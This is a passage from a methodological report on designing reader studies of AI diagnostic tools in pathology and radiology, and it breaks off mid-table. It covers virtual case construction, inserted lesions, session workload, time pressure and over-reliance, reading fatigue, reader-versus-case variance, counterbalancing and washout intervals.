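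The slides are real, and the stage follows correctly from their labels, but it need not be the stage of any actual person. *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) points out that the five slides may come from different patients. Nobody can compare an artificial patient's stage with survival, because there is no single person to follow. There is also no main tumour to examine, and the cancer in one node need not look like the cancer in the next. That probably makes little difference to an algorithm that reads each slide separately, but a pathologist might find it odd.

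The artificial patients also lack material that pathologists would have for a real patient. Pathologists examine at least three sections from different depths of a sentinel node (the first node that cancer is likely to reach), but the artificial patients have only one slide per node. Dutch rules also require a second stain if the standard one shows no cancer. The organisers used this second stain to settle unclear labels, but the contestants worked only with the standard one.

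A single wrong slide label can change an artificial patient's stage. Ahmed and Namira used a corrected version of the data in which the labels of three slides had changed from macrometastasis to micrometastasis. If one of those slides had been an artificial patient's only slide labelled macrometastasis, the correction would move that patient from pN1 to pN1mi.

Grouping also makes it harder to keep training and test data separate, because slides from one real person could belong to two artificial patients. Ahmed and Namira trained on four centres and tested on the fifth, which keeps the data separate if nobody contributed slides at more than one centre. They call the groups "constructed cases" and never treat them as verified patients, which seems right. But they calculate confidence intervals as if the groups were independent, so the intervals could be somewhat too narrow if real patients'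 slides are spread across several groups.

### Condensing a record

A researcher can also reduce a patient's notes to a one-page summary, often called a vignette. Suppose a woman arrives at hospital short of breath, and her doctors fill forty pages of notes before diagnosing a blood clot in the lung. The vignette's writer knows the diagnosis, so the summary mentions her long flight and swollen calf but leaves out her old back injury and a slightly abnormal liver test. Every fact in the summary may be true, but the writer has already separated the relevant facts from the rest, much as an expert does when cutting out the busiest part of a slide.

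The reference standard can go wrong here too. The final diagnosis may rest on a scan from the following day. If the summary stops before that scan, pneumonia might be a reasonable first guess, but a study that accepts only the final diagnosis would mark it wrong. Instead, doctors who do not know the outcome could read the summary and list the answers it supports, and that list could serve as the reference standard.

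### Inserting a lesion into a real scan

Lesion insertion adds an abnormality, either artificial or copied from another patient, to a real scan. *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* (Brandão, Borges and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether reducing noise in mammograms helped six radiologists find microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The noise reduction used a physical model of the scanner rather than machine learning.

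They copied 50 specks from real mammograms and arranged them in clusters of six. They then added one cluster to each of 100 mammograms that had no suspicious findings, changing each pixel as follows:

new value = original value × (1 − c × S)

Here S is the cluster's shape, which is zero where there is no speck, and c is the contrast. With c at 5%, the densest part of a speck reduces the X-ray signal by 5%. Finally, they cut out small squares and showed them to the radiologists four at a time, with a cluster in only one of the four.

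The researchers could set the difficulty of the task by changing the contrast, c. In a pilot test, the contrast fell after three correct answers in a row and rose after each mistake, until it settled at the level where that radiologist was right about 79% of the time. The final contrast ranged from 5.1% to 6.2% across radiologists. In the main test, the radiologists were right 78.3% of the time with the original images and 84.3% with the processed ones.

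The six-point gain is informative, but the 78.3% is not, because the researchers had aimed for it. They also report no sign of a difference between junior and senior radiologists, who scored 78.7% and 78.0% on the original images. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had matched the contrast to each radiologist's ability.

Another advantage is that the same patient can appear with and without the disease. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (2026) used 55 chest scans to test AI models that link images with text. The researchers made 48 versions of each scan with an inserted lesion and kept one clean version, so any change in a model's output had to come from the insertion. Many of the lesions were simple blurred spheres. As a check, the researchers transplanted 30 real nodules from other patients.

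The reference standard for an inserted lesion is unusually precise, since the researchers know what they added and where. But it describes the insertion, not a disease, and no biopsy can show whether an artificial cluster is malignant. Readers who can recognise the insertions as fake can also get the right answer without medical skill.

Several studies have tested whether readers can tell simulated images from real ones. In *LesionStudio* (2026), Aghakhanolia, Fowler and colleagues added 30 synthetic lesions to PET scans of eight people with lymphoma. PET shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The researchers took the shapes from real lesions, calculated the signal each would have sent to the scanner, and rebuilt the image from the combined data. A physician found 26 of the 30, along with 29 real lesions, and rated how likely each was to be synthetic. The AUC for telling them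 apart was 0.49, no better than guessing. This is encouraging, but with one reader the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 0.64, so the physician may have had a modest ability to spot the synthetic lesions. In *Observer study-based evaluation of a stochastic and physics-based method* (2021), six readers tried to pick the real PET image over a simulated one and were right 44 to 58% of the time.

Readers sometimes notice that an image is synthetic. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two breast radiology fellows told real scans from synthetic ones with AUCs of 0.787 and 0.775. Software had generated each synthetic image in full from an earlier scan of the same patient, which probably gave the fellows more to notice than a single inserted lesion would.

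Artificial cases that look real can still be easier to diagnose than real ones. In *An automated toolbox for microcalcification cluster modeling for mammographic imaging*, Van Camp, Punter and colleagues (2024) inserted artificial microcalcification clusters into mammograms. In one test, two radiologists rated the clusters about as realistic as real ones, but they could clearly tell the benign artificial clusters from the malignant ones and had more difficulty doing so with real clusters. The researchers suggest that the benign artificial clusters had too many typically benign features. A reader study with these clusters could make radiologists look better at diagnosis than they are, even if nobody suspected that the cases were artificial.

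### Why build cases at all?

Despite these problems, constructing cases lets researchers control difficulty, which is useful because they learn little from cases that every reader gets right or every reader gets wrong. It also lets them keep cases comparable in length. The xPath squares were all the same physical size, so a reader's time depended less on how much tissue a surgeon had removed. The disadvantage is that real cases vary in size, and a tool might help most with the largest.

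Construction also helps with rare conditions. A hospital may see only a few examples of an unusual tumour, but researchers can insert copies of each one into many ordinary scans. A hundred copies of the same lesion show it against a hundred different backgrounds, but they still provide only one example of how the tumour looks.

Privacy can be another reason to use a virtual case. A rewritten summary or a small piece of tissue usually reveals less about a person than a full record, and may be easier to share with readers at other hospitals. But removing personal details makes some questions impossible to answer. In a pilot study in *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*, the researchers received slides without patient information, so they could not balance the set across patient subgroups.

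These advantages are greatest when a study compares two conditions on the same cases, because a slightly easy set is easy in both. But whatever the researchers removed may have mattered more to one condition, as with the tissue missing from the xPath cases. To judge this, someone reading the paper needs to know how the researchers made the cases.

### What a paper should report

*Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* applies a checklist called CLEARR-AI, which includes items on how researchers collected expert labels and prepared images. For virtual cases, a paper should also give these facts:

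- how many real patients the material came from, and whether any patient contributed to more than one case
- what a clinician would normally have received, such as 14 cores or three years of earlier scans, and how much of it the researchers kept
- who chose the parts, by what rule, and whether that person knew the diagnosis or had seen the AI's output
- how many possible cases the researchers discarded, and why
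- whether the reference standard describes the part, the specimen or the patient
- who set the reference standard, and whether they saw anything that the readers did not
- for a cut-out region, its size and whether it contains the area that decided the patient's diagnosis
- for combined material, the rule for combining it and for working out the overall diagnosis
- for a condensed record, the point in the patient's care where the summary stops
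- for an inserted lesion, its origin, how visible the researchers made it, and whether clinicians could tell it from a real one
- what the readers knew about how the cases were made, and whether they could zoom, see earlier images or order tests

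## Setting the size of a case and the workload of a session

Researchers who build virtual cases also have to decide how large to make each case and how many to give each reader. Larger cases are closer to clinical work, but fewer fit into a session. Size can also change the result, because a tool that slows readers on a small case may save them time on a large one.

### The time budget

A session divides up roughly as follows:

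session length = introduction and training + number of cases × (reading time + form-filling) + interview

Gu and colleagues give no full breakdown of their 70-minute xPath sessions, but plausible figures would be 25 minutes for the introduction and training and 15 for the interview. That leaves 30 minutes. If each case takes seven minutes to read and three to write up, a participant can finish three:

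25 + 3 × (7 + 3) + 15 = 70

Making the cases small enough to read in half the time would give participants time for only one more case, because the form would still take three minutes. Halving the training would also make time for one more. A full meningioma case takes about an hour, so nobody could finish one in a session.

Other pathology studies have also produced few readings per session. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023) tested a tool that guides pathologists around a slide. Sessions averaged about 65 minutes and produced two readings each. Participants watched a ten-minute tutorial, assessed one scan with the tool and another without it, and then gave an interview.

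Training takes up a smaller share of each reader's time if the same people read more cases. For *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), pathologists estimated the density of immune cells in selected regions of tumours. The compulsory training took about 30 minutes, and each batch of regions took another 30 to 40 minutes on a screen. Training therefore took up nearly half the time of someone who read one batch, but would have taken up less than a fifth for someone who read four. Batches took twice as long on a microscope, because readers had to wait for a motorised stage to move the slide.

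Researchers can also save time by running the AI in advance. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026), a study with 120 lung cancer cases, the software analysed the next case while the reader was working on the current one. But if a hospital runs the software only when a doctor opens the case, its doctors will wait longer than the study's readers did.

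### How much of a case xPath showed

The two squares in an xPath virtual case, each 7.5 millimetres wide, covered about 112 square millimetres in total. Gu and colleagues describe a whole slide image as roughly 100,000 pixels a side. At the same resolution, that is 25 millimetres, which gives an area of 625 square millimetres. A virtual case therefore covered about 18% of the area of one slide image and under 2% of the area of ten. A real case usually has more than ten slides.

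These percentages understate the share of the tissue that participants saw, because much of a slide image is empty glass. If tissue filled a third of each slide image and all of both squares, a virtual case would contain 54% of the tissue on one slide, or about 5% of the tissue on ten slides.

The cuts reduced the reading time by a smaller proportion than the area, probably because the expert had chosen squares with a lot to examine, whereas a pathologist with a full case can skim some slides. Participants without AI needed about six minutes for a virtual case, a tenth of the estimated hour for a full one. Researchers therefore can't estimate the reading time by scaling it down in proportion to the area, and need to time a few cases with people like their readers.

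### How a slower tool can become a faster one

Without AI, the time to search a case grows with the amount of tissue. With AI, the reader also has to open the list of findings, check the evidence and decide whether to trust it, and some of that work takes about as long on a small case as on a large one. The times might look like this, where A is the amount of tissue and A = 1 is one virtual case:

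time without AI = a + b × A

time with AI = c + d × A

Here a and c are the fixed costs, and b and d are the extra minutes for each further unit of tissue. If the AI has the higher fixed cost but the lower cost per unit, the two times are equal when:

A = (c − a) ÷ (b − d)

The numbers in the table are invented, but the times per virtual case, six minutes without AI and seven with it, are close to the averages in the xPath study.

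| Amount of tissue (A) | No AI (1 + 5A) | AI, mostly fixed checking (5 + 2A) | AI, checking grows with tissue (1 + 6A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 min | 7 min | 7 min |
| 2 | 11 min | 9 min | 13 min |
| 5 | 26 min | 15 min | 31 min |
| 10 | 51 min | 25 min | 61 min |

If the time spent checking is mostly fixed, working with the tool takes as long as working without it when a case is one and a third times the size of the virtual case, and half as long when a case is ten times the size. If checking time grows with the amount of tissue, the tool never catches up. A study that uses only one size of case can't show which is true, so the extra 77 seconds that participants spent with xPath can't be used to predict how long it would take on a full case.

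xPath's design suggests something in between. Pathologists had the same eight criteria to go through whatever the size of the case. For one of them, clusters of small cells, the software recommended at most ten patches per slide, however much tissue the slide held. But a case with ten slides could then produce a hundred patches, so the cost was fixed for each slide and not for each case. False alarms would also become more numerous as the tissue increased.

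The simplest solution is to use two sizes of case. If some virtual cases had two squares and others had eight, the researchers could estimate, for each condition, how much work a case takes regardless of its size and how much each square adds. They would still have to guess about cases much larger than eight squares, but they would have some evidence to base the guess on.

The size of a case could affect accuracy in a similar way. A reader with more tissue to search has more chances to miss something, so a good detector can help more. A large case also makes it more tempting to look only where the AI points.

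### CAMELYON16: 129 slides in two hours

CAMELYON16, the contest that preceded CAMELYON17, compared algorithms with pathologists working under a time limit. Research teams submitted 32 algorithms for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, and the organisers published the results in 2017. The test set had 129 slides, each from a different patient. Eighty contained no cancer, 22 contained a macrometastasis, and 27 contained a micrometastasis as their largest metastasis.

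Eleven pathologists in the Netherlands examined the glass slides with a microscope and rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". The organisers asked them to finish in about two hours but did not penalise anyone who took longer. The pathologists took 72 to 180 minutes. The median was 120 minutes, or 56 seconds per slide.

Another pathologist, with no time limit, examined the same slides on a screen and marked every metastasis. This took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

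| | Time for 129 slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists with a time limit (average) | 2 hours (median) | 62.8% | 98.5% | 0.810 |
| One pathologist with no time limit | about 30 hours | 93.8% | 98.7% | 0.966 |
| Best algorithm | not recorded | | | 0.994 |

Seven of the 32 algorithms had a significantly higher AUC than the group of 11 pathologists. The best algorithm's lead over the pathologist with no time limit was much smaller, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The algorithm's apparent advantage therefore depended heavily on which pathologists it was compared with.

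The group's errors were mostly missed micrometastases. On average, the 11 pathologists found 92.9% of the macrometastases but only 38.3% of the micrometastases, and even the best of them missed 37% of the slides with only micrometastases. One would expect hurried readers to make these errors, because a deposit less than 2 mm across is easy to miss at low magnification.

The time limit may not explain the whole gap. The pathologist with no limit also worked on a screen instead of a microscope, had to mark each metastasis, and may have been unusually good at the task. To measure the effect of the time limit alone, the organisers would have needed the same 11 people to read the slides again with no limit.

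It is unclear whether the two-hour limit was realistic. The organisers chose it after preliminary tests with four other pathologists, and some of the 11 pathologists in the study finished well within it. But more than a third of the slides contained cancer, and over half of those had only small deposits. Ordinary lymph node work includes a far higher proportion of healthy slides, so it probably takes less time per slide.

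A more important difference is that the contest left out the second stain and deeper sections that follow the first look in Dutch hospitals. Pathologists can reasonably look at the first slide quickly when those checks will follow, but in the contest they worked at that pace without them. Two hours may therefore be a fair estimate of how long pathologists would spend on a first look, but 62.8% is not a fair estimate of the share of cancers they would find by the time they signed the report.

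Time pressure in CAMELYON16 exaggerated the gap between pathologists and AI, but AI has also outperformed pathologists in later studies with much less time pressure. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI model called BRAVE with eight pathologists. On 100 breast biopsies, the pathologists alone had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 88.4%, while BRAVE alone scored 100%. BRAVE's lead was 5.5 percentage points on frozen sections, which are slides prepared quickly during an operation, and less than one point on tissue surgically removed after chemotherapy.

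### Does time pressure increase over-reliance?

A rushed reader may also treat the AI's output differently. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 small tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

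The AI was a real cell detector trained on only one of the three image collections in the test. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so participants had good reason to be cautious. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown seemed to do less harm when the AI was present, but the experiment was too small to show that this was more than chance (p = 0.46 for the interaction).

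To measure over-reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which one type of DNA test requires. They counted the times when a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the participant then moved to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI helped a participant correct a mistake. The AI reduced the average error, but following it across this cut-off introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected.

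Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because a person's visual estimates vary from day to day. A second round of unassisted estimates would have shown how many.

Over-reliance occurred equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 cases each. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made the errors worse, because the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. This is weak evidence, because the cases were few and the errors varied widely. A rough t-test, calculated for this report from the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

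There is better evidence that participants leaned more on the AI when they were short of time. The researchers measured reliance as:

reliance = change from first estimate ÷ (change from first estimate + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

For example, if a participant first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40% and the participant then changes to 30%, the reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. Zero means the participant ignored the AI, and one means they adopted its answer. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This small increase could help or hurt, depending on whether the AI is right.

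It is also hard to know how far this applies to a clinic, or even to a study session with many cases. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many cases to finish, not because each case is timed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same experiment, adds that participants may have been less careful than usual because the images came without clinical background.

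A time limit may also be too generous to create any pressure. Xu and colleagues set a limit of ten minutes for each frozen section to imitate the urgency of an operation in progress, but no reader reached it. Researchers who want to study urgency need to check that their readers are short of time, and those who don't should tell readers they can take as long as they need.

### Does performance fall during a long session?

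The best evidence on long sessions comes from routine practice. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,937,312 mammogram readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme. They defined a batch as a run of readings with no break of 15 minutes or more, and estimated performance at each position in the batch, adjusting for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists.

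| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 35 seconds |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 27 seconds |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 23 seconds |

Later in a batch, radiologists found slightly fewer of the cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They also read faster, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that the faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in true positives.

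The Norwegian radiologists seem to have become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious, while remaining just as able to tell cancers from healthy breasts. In a standard model of such decisions, the suspicion scores of healthy and diseased cases form two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between the curves measures how well a reader can tell the two groups apart. For the Norwegian figures, that distance is 2.83 standard deviations at the 10th position and 2.82 at the 150th (calculated here). Backmann and colleagues suggest that the reluctance may arise because people who have seen a long run of healthy cases expect the next one to be healthy too.

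The sensitivities are probably too high at every position, because they include only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram had flagged. The researchers also excluded the first three readings in each batch from the adjusted analysis because these contained about twice as many detected cancers as later ones, apparently because staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases and they read those first. A reader study can avoid this problem by randomizing the order of cases.

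For most reader studies, the effect of batch length seems too small to worry about, as long as both conditions get the same share of early and late cases. Sensitivity fell by 2.7 points over 140 mammograms, while the review by Zhao and colleagues found an average gain from AI of 13 points. But if every reader did the assisted cases last, readers' growing reluctance to call a case suspicious would make the AI look slightly worse for sensitivity and slightly better for specificity.

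The evidence on other kinds of case is less clear. Backmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sensitivity fell and specificity rose over 100 chest X-rays, 60 X-rays of possible fractures or 100 chest CT scans, but not over sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. European guidelines from 2006 give 30 to 40 minutes as the point when performance begins to suffer, based mainly on expert opinion. Participants in the xPath study graded for only about 18 minutes, so reading fatigue was probably not a serious problem there.

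### Why more readers can't make up for too few cases

In Gallas's variance formula, adding readers reduces the reader part, only adding cases reduces the case part, and adding either reduces the interaction part. When a study measures how much an AI tool improves accuracy, the reader part is large if the tool helps some people much more than others, and the case part is large if it helps on some cases and does harm on others. The interaction part also includes variation from the same person answering the same case differently on another day.

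Here is an example with invented but plausible numbers. The benefit of the tool varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and between cases with one of 30 points, and the interaction part has one of 60 points. Before dividing by the numbers of readers and cases, the three parts are the squares of these figures: 100, 900 and 3,600. With 12 readers and six cases, the variance is:

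100 ÷ 12 + 900 ÷ 6 + 3,600 ÷ 72 = 8 + 150 + 50 = 208

The standard error is the square root of this, or about 14 points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 28 points on either side of the result. The next table shows what happens with other numbers of readers and cases.

| Readers | Cases | Readings per reader | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 14.4 points |
| 100 | 6 | 12 | 12.5 points |
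| Unlimited | 6 | 12 | 12.2 points |
| 4 | 18 | 36 | 11.2 points |
| 12 | 60 | 120 | 5.3 points |

With six cases, the cases contribute 150 to the variance however many readers take part. Going from 12 readers to 100 would make recruitment far harder but reduce the standard error by only two points. Four readers with 18 cases each would give a smaller standard error than 100 readers with six. The xPath study used six test cases, and because nobody read the same case under both conditions, its uncertainty was probably greater than in the first row.

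Adding cases cannot always make up for having too few readers. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, present free software for calculating how many readers and cases a study needs. Their example is based on a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan from 114 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a new study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

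Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, if the conclusion is to apply to other readers and other cases. If that is impossible, researchers can treat either the readers or the cases as fixed. Treating six cases as fixed removes the variance due to cases and narrows the confidence interval, but the conclusion applies only to those six cases. This is legitimate for an early test of a design, as long as the researchers state the limitation. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often don't report which populations their results apply to.

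The formula also shows that if the time available allows either six ten-minute cases or 30 two-minute cases, choosing the larger cases makes the part of the variance that comes from cases five times as big. Researchers would be measuring something closer to clinical work, but much less precisely.

### Studies that asked for more time

Some research teams have avoided much of this trade-off by getting far more than an hour of each pathologist's time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, eight pathologists each read 239 cases twice, once with BRAVE and once without, four weeks apart. These included 39 surgical cases with 542 slides, or about 14 slides per case, in which the pathologists had to decide whether any cancer remained after chemotherapy.

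Readings took 158 seconds on average without AI and 133 seconds with it, a reduction of 16%. The paper gives 18.8%, which comes from dividing the difference by the shorter time. If those averages cover all the readings, each pathologist spent about 19 hours on the study.

The surgical cases must have been much quicker to read than a full meningioma case. Without AI, they could not have averaged more than about 16 minutes each, even if the other 200 cases had taken no time. One likely reason is that the pathologists had to answer a single yes-or-no question and could stop as soon as they found cancer, while a meningioma grade depends on many features. Narrowing the question is therefore another way to fit a full case into the time available, although the result covers only part of what a pathologist would report.

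With AI, balanced accuracy on the surgical cases rose from 87.0% to 91.8%. The p-value was 0.048, compared with less than 0.001 for the biopsies and for the frozen sections, which had 100 cases each. Even 0.048 is probably too low, because the statistical model grouped the readings by pathologist but not by case, and so took little account of how much the result might change with a different 39 patients.

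An overlapping team set an even larger workload in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight pathologists each read 658 lung cases twice, for a total of 1,316 readings per pathologist. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and the median reading time fell by 18.3%. At two and a half minutes per reading, roughly the pace in the BRAVE study, each pathologist would have needed about 55 hours. The uncertainty from sampling cases is small because there were so many, but there were only eight readers, and pathologists who agree to such a workload may not be typical.

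Workload remains a problem even without a time limit. In *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026), 31 pathologists answered questions about cases from six countries to set a standard for judging AI models. They could pause and take as long as they liked. Even so, the researchers concluded that it was "not feasible" for pathologists at every level of expertise to read all 300 cases. They chose 115 cases and had one specialist and three residents read each one. Two further pathologists read 60 of those cases.

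The DALPHIN cases were also virtual. Each consisted of a low-resolution overview and a few detailed regions chosen by the pathologist who contributed the case. Readers had no time limit, which probably made their answers more careful, but they could leave in the middle of a case, so their reading times mean little.

| Study | Readers | Readings per reader | What a case contained |
|---|---|---|---|
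| Gu and colleagues | 12 | 2 to 5 | Two squares of tissue, some with a second stain |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 | 478 | Whole slides, about 14 per surgical case |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 | 1,316 | Whole slides |
| Lems and colleagues | 31 | 3 to 55 | An overview and selected regions |

A team that can't get 19 hours from each reader could still combine the two approaches. Readers could spend most of the session on short virtual cases, which measure accuracy precisely in the least reader time. Each reader could then read one or two full cases in a separate sitting, with different readers taking different cases. A few dozen full readings would be too few to measure accuracy well, but they could show whether the tool saves time on cases of the size pathologists actually receive.

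## Counterbalancing, washout and the sharing of cases among readers

Suppose pathologists in a reader study take five minutes per case without an AI tool and four minutes with it. The tool may have saved them a minute, but something else could explain the difference:

- practice, if they used the AI last and had got better at the task by then
- fatigue, if they read without the AI last and had slowed down
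- memory, if they had already seen the cases they read with the AI
- case difficulty, if the cases they read with the AI were easier
- carryover, if working in one condition changed how they worked in the other

Differences in accuracy can have the same causes. Researchers can rule out most of these causes by choosing carefully who reads which cases, in which condition and in what order.

### How order distorts a result

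A simple model treats the time for one reading as a sum:

reading time = reader's usual time + extra time for the case + effect of AI + effect of order + chance

Say a typical reading takes 300 seconds, the AI saves 30 seconds, and readers are 60 seconds faster the second time because of practice. Leaving chance aside, the times are:

| | First reading | Second reading | Apparent saving from AI |
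|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who start without AI | 300 s | 210 s (with AI) | 90 s |
| Readers who start with AI | 270 s (with AI) | 240 s | −30 s |

If everyone uses the AI second, the measured saving is 90 seconds, three times the true figure. If eight of 12 readers use it second, the average saving is (8 × 90 − 4 × 30) ÷ 12 = 50 seconds. With six readers in each order, which researchers call counterbalancing, the average is the true 30 seconds.

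Researchers can also correct an unequal split afterwards. If they average the eight readers and the four readers separately and weight the two averages equally, they again get (90 − 30) ÷ 2 = 30 seconds, though the estimate is a little less precise. They can't make this correction when everyone uses the AI second.

### When balancing the order is not enough

Counterbalancing works in this example because the second reading is 60 seconds faster whichever condition came first. But if readers also learn where to look from the AI, those who start with it might be another 40 seconds faster when they later read without it. Their second reading would then take 200 seconds instead of 240, and the AI would seem to slow them by 70 seconds. Readers who start without AI would still seem to save 90 seconds with it. With equal groups, the estimated saving would be (90 − 70) ÷ 2 = 10 seconds, although the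 AI really saves 30.

In general, with equal groups:

measured saving = true saving + (carryover into assisted reading − carryover into unassisted reading) ÷ 2

Here carryover means any speed-up beyond the ordinary effect of order. It cancels out if it is the same whichever condition comes first. Otherwise it biases the result, and adding more readers makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

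Using only each person's first reading avoids the problem, because nothing can have carried over yet. In the example, this gives an estimated saving of 300 − 270 = 30 seconds. But it requires comparing different people, whose reading times vary a lot. If readers' usual times have a standard deviation of 90 seconds, the standard error with six readers per group is about 52 seconds, far too large to detect a saving of 30. Checking for carryover is just as hard, because it also requires comparing the two groups. Researchers running a small study therefore usually have to assume that unequal carryover is not a serious problem.

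### What the designs cost

The table shows how much time each reader would need in a study with 60 cases and two conditions. The times are based on five minutes for a reading and two minutes for looking at a case again with the AI immediately after reading it without the AI.

| Design | Time per reader | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every case twice, with a washout | 10 hours | Readers have forgotten the cases |
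| Different cases in each condition | 5 hours | Case difficulty balances out |
| Without AI, then with it, in one pass | 7 hours | A second look alone would change little |
| Split-plot, with two groups reading 30 cases each, twice | 5 hours | Readers have forgotten the cases, and 30 cases are enough for each reader |

### Reading the same cases twice

When each reader sees every case both with and without AI, neither the reader's skill nor the difficulty of the case can favour one condition. But this design doubles the readers' work, and they may remember the cases.

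In the 2020 prostate study by Steiner and colleagues, pathologists switched between assisted and unassisted reading every ten cases, and waited at least four weeks before reading the same cases in the other condition. Frequent switching gives both conditions a share of the early, unpractised readings and the late, tired ones, though the shares may not be quite equal. If four blocks run in the order no AI, AI, no AI, AI, the AI blocks come slightly later on average. The order no AI, AI, AI, no AI balances the effects of practice and fatigue, provided that readers improve or tire at a steady rate. But frequent switching gives readers more opportunities to carry habits from one condition to the other.

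In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, by contrast, four pathologists read every case first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with a tool called Paige Prostate. They also used a different slide viewer for the second reading, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the AI, the viewer and the reading order. The pathologists could consult the original diagnostic report whenever they would have wanted a second opinion, so they may have seen the original diagnosis for some of the hardest cases before reading them with the AI.

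*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Digital System for Histologic Classification* had a better balance in the order of conditions. Fifteen pathologists classified 100 slides of bowel polyps, once with a microscope and once with an AI system on a screen. Eight started with the microscope and seven with the AI. This slight imbalance matters little. With the figures in the earlier example, it would give a saving of 34 seconds instead of 30. A more important limitation is that the pathologists used a screen only with the AI, so the study tests the whole system rather than the AI alone.

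### How long should the washout last?

The interval between readings was at least two weeks in the Paige Prostate study and at least 12 weeks in the polyp study. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, a study of doctors who examine the cervix for precancerous changes, used six weeks. It justified this interval by citing earlier research that had linked it with less recall, but noted that several digital pathology studies had used a minimum of three weeks. This range suggests that researchers often choose the interval by convention.

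A study can lose readers during a long washout interval. In the colposcopy study, 71 people enrolled but only 38 completed both surveys. Some of the others may have dropped out for unrelated reasons, but each extra sitting increases the risk of losing readers.

The effect of memory depends on what readers remember. If they only recognise an image and find their way around it faster, the second reading is quicker in both conditions, and counterbalancing deals with it. It is worse if they remember their answer. Suppose the AI raises accuracy by ten percentage points, but readers repeat their earlier answer in 20% of cases. Those who start without AI copy some of their unassisted answers into the assisted reading, and those who start with AI do the opposite. Both groups then show a gain of only eight points:

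measured gain = true gain × (1 − share of answers repeated from memory)

Balancing the order of reading with and without AI does not correct for readers' memory of the cases, because memory shrinks the difference in accuracy by the same amount in both groups. A study with too short a washout could therefore understate how much an AI tool improves or worsens accuracy.

Researchers could test readers' memory directly by mixing new cases into the second session and asking which cases looked familiar. If readers recognised 40% of the repeated cases but also "recognised" 30% of the new ones, they would mostly be guessing. The test would add only a few minutes if the cases were short. Its result would probably not apply to other kinds of case. A radiologist is unlikely to remember one ordinary mammogram among 500, but a pathologist who spends ten minutes on each of a handful of tumours may remember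 them all.

### NaviPath: different cases in each condition

The NaviPath researchers interviewed six pathology professionals about how they search slides and found that pathologists might recognise a tumour by its outline and remember where its busiest areas were, even several months later. They did not measure this, but it suggests that a washout of a few weeks would not have been safe. Cropping out the outline, as the xPath researchers did, would not have worked because the NaviPath study tested how people navigate a complete slide.

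In *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, each of the 15 participants read one scan with the tool, which points out areas likely to contain mitoses, and a different scan with an ordinary viewer. The researchers counterbalanced the order across participants, who were 13 residents, one fellow and one attending. The six test scans showed breast tumours from dogs and came from a public dataset in which experts had already marked the mitoses.

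They measured precision, the share of the cells a participant reported that really were mitoses, and recall, the share of real mitoses that the participant reported. The averages were:

| | Ordinary viewer | NaviPath | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Time per scan | 10 min 27 s | 13 min 8 s | |

Both improvements over the ordinary viewer were statistically significant. Participants also scored higher with NaviPath than the AI did alone, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI's scores also depended partly on the participants, because the researchers calculated them only within the areas each participant had visited.

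As in the xPath study, the result depends on the two conditions getting equally difficult cases. The paper lists who read what, which makes it possible to check:

| Scan | Readings with ordinary viewer | Readings with NaviPath |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
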